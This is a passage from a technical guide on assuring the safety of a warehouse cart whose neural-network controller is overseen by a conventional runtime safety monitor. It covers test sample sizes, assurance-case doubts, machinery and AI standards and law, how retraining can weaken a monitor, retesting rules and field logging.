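| At least 99% of hazards detected | 299 tests | 473 tests | 628 tests |

By the same standard, the 29 of 31 silent failures that FAME caught support a detection rate of only about 81%.

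The engineers have to choose a column before they start testing. If they plan 59 tests but extend the series to 93 when the monitor misses one hazard, a monitor that detects exactly 95% of hazards has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of at most 5%.

The calculation for false stops assumes that they occur independently and at a constant rate. Ten carts can collect 3,000 hours in 38 eight-hour shifts, but if all ten drive in the same dry month, they provide little evidence about wet floors. The calculation for detection assumes that each test is an independent sample of the hazards the cart will meet. Fifty-nine runs at the same dummy in the same aisle provide little more evidence than one run. The engineers need to vary the person's clothing, speed, direction and hiding place, roughly in the proportions they expect in the warehouse. Both calculations also assume that the system stays the same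 throughout.

### The argument an assessor should see

Test results make a case for approval only when someone explains why they support the claim that the cart is safe. Bloomfield and colleagues structure this explanation as claims, arguments and evidence. A broad claim, such as "The cart does not hit people in this warehouse", is split into narrower ones that evidence can support. Each split needs its own justification, because the narrower claims might all be true without establishing the broad one.

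They also recommend recording defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. For the cart, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt the assessor should raise |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover every way the cart could hit someone | Hazard tables with a rule for each row | Do they include reversing and turning on the spot? |
| The monitor detects people in time | Staged approaches; measured delays | Did anyone test dark trousers or a person lying down? |
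| Braking prevents the collision | Brake tests; paired simulations | Were the brakes worn and the cart fully loaded? |
| One fault can't disable the network and the monitor together | Circuit plans; fault injection | What happens when the shared battery's voltage drops? |
| Staff will leave the monitor switched on | Count of false stops in the field | Has anyone already found a way around it? |
| The approved versions are running | Version log | Who can change a threshold? |

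Engineers can answer a doubt with more evidence or a simpler design. They can also narrow the claim, for example by limiting the cart to aisles where staff wear reflective shoes. A doubt that nobody can answer should stay in the document so that the person who accepts the risk knows about it.

In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the monitor's checks because it could make the checks impossible to verify. They also consider methods for combining separate doubts into one confidence figure to be a research topic. An assessor should therefore distrust a single number such as "99.9% safe" unless its derivation accounts for the doubts in the last column.

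### What standards and law ask for

The established standards for safety software were written for ordinary programs. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, name DO-178C for aircraft, EN 50128 for railways and ISO 26262 for cars. They point out that a learned component gets its behaviour mainly from data instead of written instructions, and that chance plays a part in the learning. Their paper describes the situation in 2021, but the difference remains. It favours a monitor like the cart's, which is a small conventional program that engineers can develop under the existing standards even though the network doesn't fit them.

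For machinery, ISO 13849-1:2023 grades safety functions by performance level. Level d, a common target for detecting people, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To support that by testing alone, a single cart would have to run for about 3 million hours, or 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the components and how the circuit detects faults. The result covers random hardware failures, but not cases where a working scanner can't detect a person.

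ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. It doesn't apply to warehouse carts, but it is useful to the cart's engineers because it addresses the safety argument for an AI system and the measures taken during operation.

ASTM F3269 comes closest to a standard for external monitors. The 2017 edition, which Bloomfield and colleagues cite, covered the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, F3269-21, covers aircraft systems more generally and describes an arrangement much like Simplex, with a recovery function as the fallback.

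The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its second set of guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed formal specifications in November 2025. In the guidance, the agency asks applicants to document optimisations such as quantisation and assess their effect on the model. They must also judge whether the evidence about learning and explainability is sufficient. If it isn't, they need additional risk mitigation, such as a monitor with a conventional backup.

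In the EU, the cart falls under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires third-party assessment for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A monitor with fixed rules falls outside that category. The manufacturer must also make a log of later safety-software versions available for five years after each upload. A warehouse operator can become subject to the manufacturer's legal duties by making an unplanned change that creates a new hazard and requires new protective devices.

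The EU's AI Act can classify an AI system as high-risk when it is a safety component of a regulated product. A fixed distance rule is unlikely to count as AI, but the network that steers the cart does. The duties for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Companies should check the amended text of both laws to see how they divide the requirements for machinery.

### When a better network makes the monitor less effective

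Testing the network and the monitor separately would be convenient. If the network causes ten dangerous situations per 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 90% of them, one collision per 1,000 hours remains. After retraining the network, the engineers would only need to measure its rate of dangerous situations again.

Terrosi and colleagues showed in 2022 why this calculation can fail. They trained a neural network to drive a car in a simulator and saved five versions along the way. The monitor, which used a laser scanner and conventional software, stayed the same. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. The table compares the second version with the fifth, the two safest without a monitor:

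| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In every row, the later network was safer than the earlier one without the monitor but less safe with it. Training had removed many of the mistakes that the monitor could correct and left more of those that it couldn't. Engineers who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

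The same could happen to the cart. Suppose the old network causes 90 dangerous approaches to people in the open, of which the monitor catches 99%, and 10 to people stepping out from behind racks, of which it catches 20%. The monitor misses about 9 in total. The new network causes only 10 of the first kind but 20 of the second, because it drives faster past racks. It causes 70% fewer dangerous approaches overall, yet the monitor misses about 16.

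The 2022 experiment used a crude car that crashed every few kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues present it as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common the effect is. The experiment shows that a safety argument can't just assume the effect is absent.

Later work deals with the opposite case, in which the machine changes and the safety component doesn't. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) studied a shield (a safety filter) that calculates braking distance from the vehicle's mass and brake force. They linked the shield to the engineering models that contain those values, so that changing the models updates it automatically. The learned controller can't be updated by formula, so it has to meet performance thresholds again, after retraining if necessary.

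In a simulated vehicle that had to avoid ten obstacles, this approach reportedly maintained the safety guarantees after changes. On the cart, a new battery that adds 20% to the weight would have the same effect as worn brakes. A monitor that still used the old deceleration would brake almost 0.7 m too late at full speed.

### A rule for retesting

Approval has to apply to a particular combination of network, monitor, sensors, thresholds, machine and site. After any change, the engineers can go through the safety argument, mark every claim whose evidence depends on the changed part, and repeat the tests behind those claims. If they can't explain why a result would stay the same, they treat it as out of date.

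| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | The share of hazards the monitor catches; its timing under load | Paired simulation, hardware test, field run without authority |
| Quantised or recompiled network | The network's outputs; memory use and timing | Replay, paired simulation, hardware test |
| New or relocated sensor | Blind spots, delays, measurement errors | All five stages and the staged approaches |
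| New threshold or persistence rule | Both missed hazards and false alarms | Replay, paired simulation, staged approaches, field run |
| New site or layout | The list of hazards; floor grip; how people move | Hazard analysis, brake tests, simulation, field run |
| Heavier load or different brakes | The protective distance | Brake tests, paired simulation, staged approaches |

During a field test on a cart already in service, the approved monitor can stay in control while the new version only logs its decisions. This works for a new threshold, but a new network changes how the cart drives, so testing one requires an attendant or another independent protection.

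Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the parts together after every change takes much more work than testing them separately. Engineers can reduce this work by combining several updates into one release and automating the simulations. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend starting with a limited rollout, and warn that postponing an update can also be risky if the current version has a serious flaw.

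Both the decision rules and the network need version numbers, as Darvishi recommends. At start-up, the monitor can compare all the version numbers with the approved list and keep the cart parked if they don't match. Without this check, a routine software update could put an untested combination of versions into service.

Sometimes the monitor itself needs an update. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, retraining only the barrier stopped the alarms in the simulated system that never left its safe set. For another system, the team retrained the barrier and the controller together.

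### Field records that reveal drift

Some changes happen without a decision, as brakes wear, dust collects and staff find new shortcuts. The cart should keep records that make such changes visible:

| Record | What a change can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every trigger, with its rule, distance, speed and the preceding seconds | New causes of false alarms; a network that drives closer to people |
| Bumper contacts and near misses without a trigger | Missed hazards |
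| Stopping distance in each hard stop | Worn brakes, heavier loads, a slippery floor |
| Longest check time and chip temperature in each shift | Growing delays |
| Missing, late or frozen scans | A failing scanner or cable |
| Manual resets, overrides and how long each took | Staff who no longer look before they press the button |
| Versions of the network, rules, thresholds and map | Changes that nobody reported |

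A drop in the number of triggers needs explaining as much as a rise does. Suppose the monitor normally triggers ten times a week. If triggers are independent, 20 or more in one week would occur by chance about once in 290 weeks. A week with none would be far rarer and may mean that the scanner has stopped detecting people.

Trigger records don't include hazards that the monitor missed. To find these, the engineers also need a person to review randomly chosen recordings from periods without a trigger, and staff need an easy way to report near misses.

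Ferreira and colleagues recommend keeping the data that a monitor flags so that engineers can later label them, retrain the network on them and use them to test future versions. The cart's engineers should use separate recordings for retraining and testing. Retraining on flagged data also teaches the network to avoid the situations that the monitor catches best. This could produce the effect that Terrosi and colleagues observed, so the new network has to go through the paired simulations before it replaces the old one.
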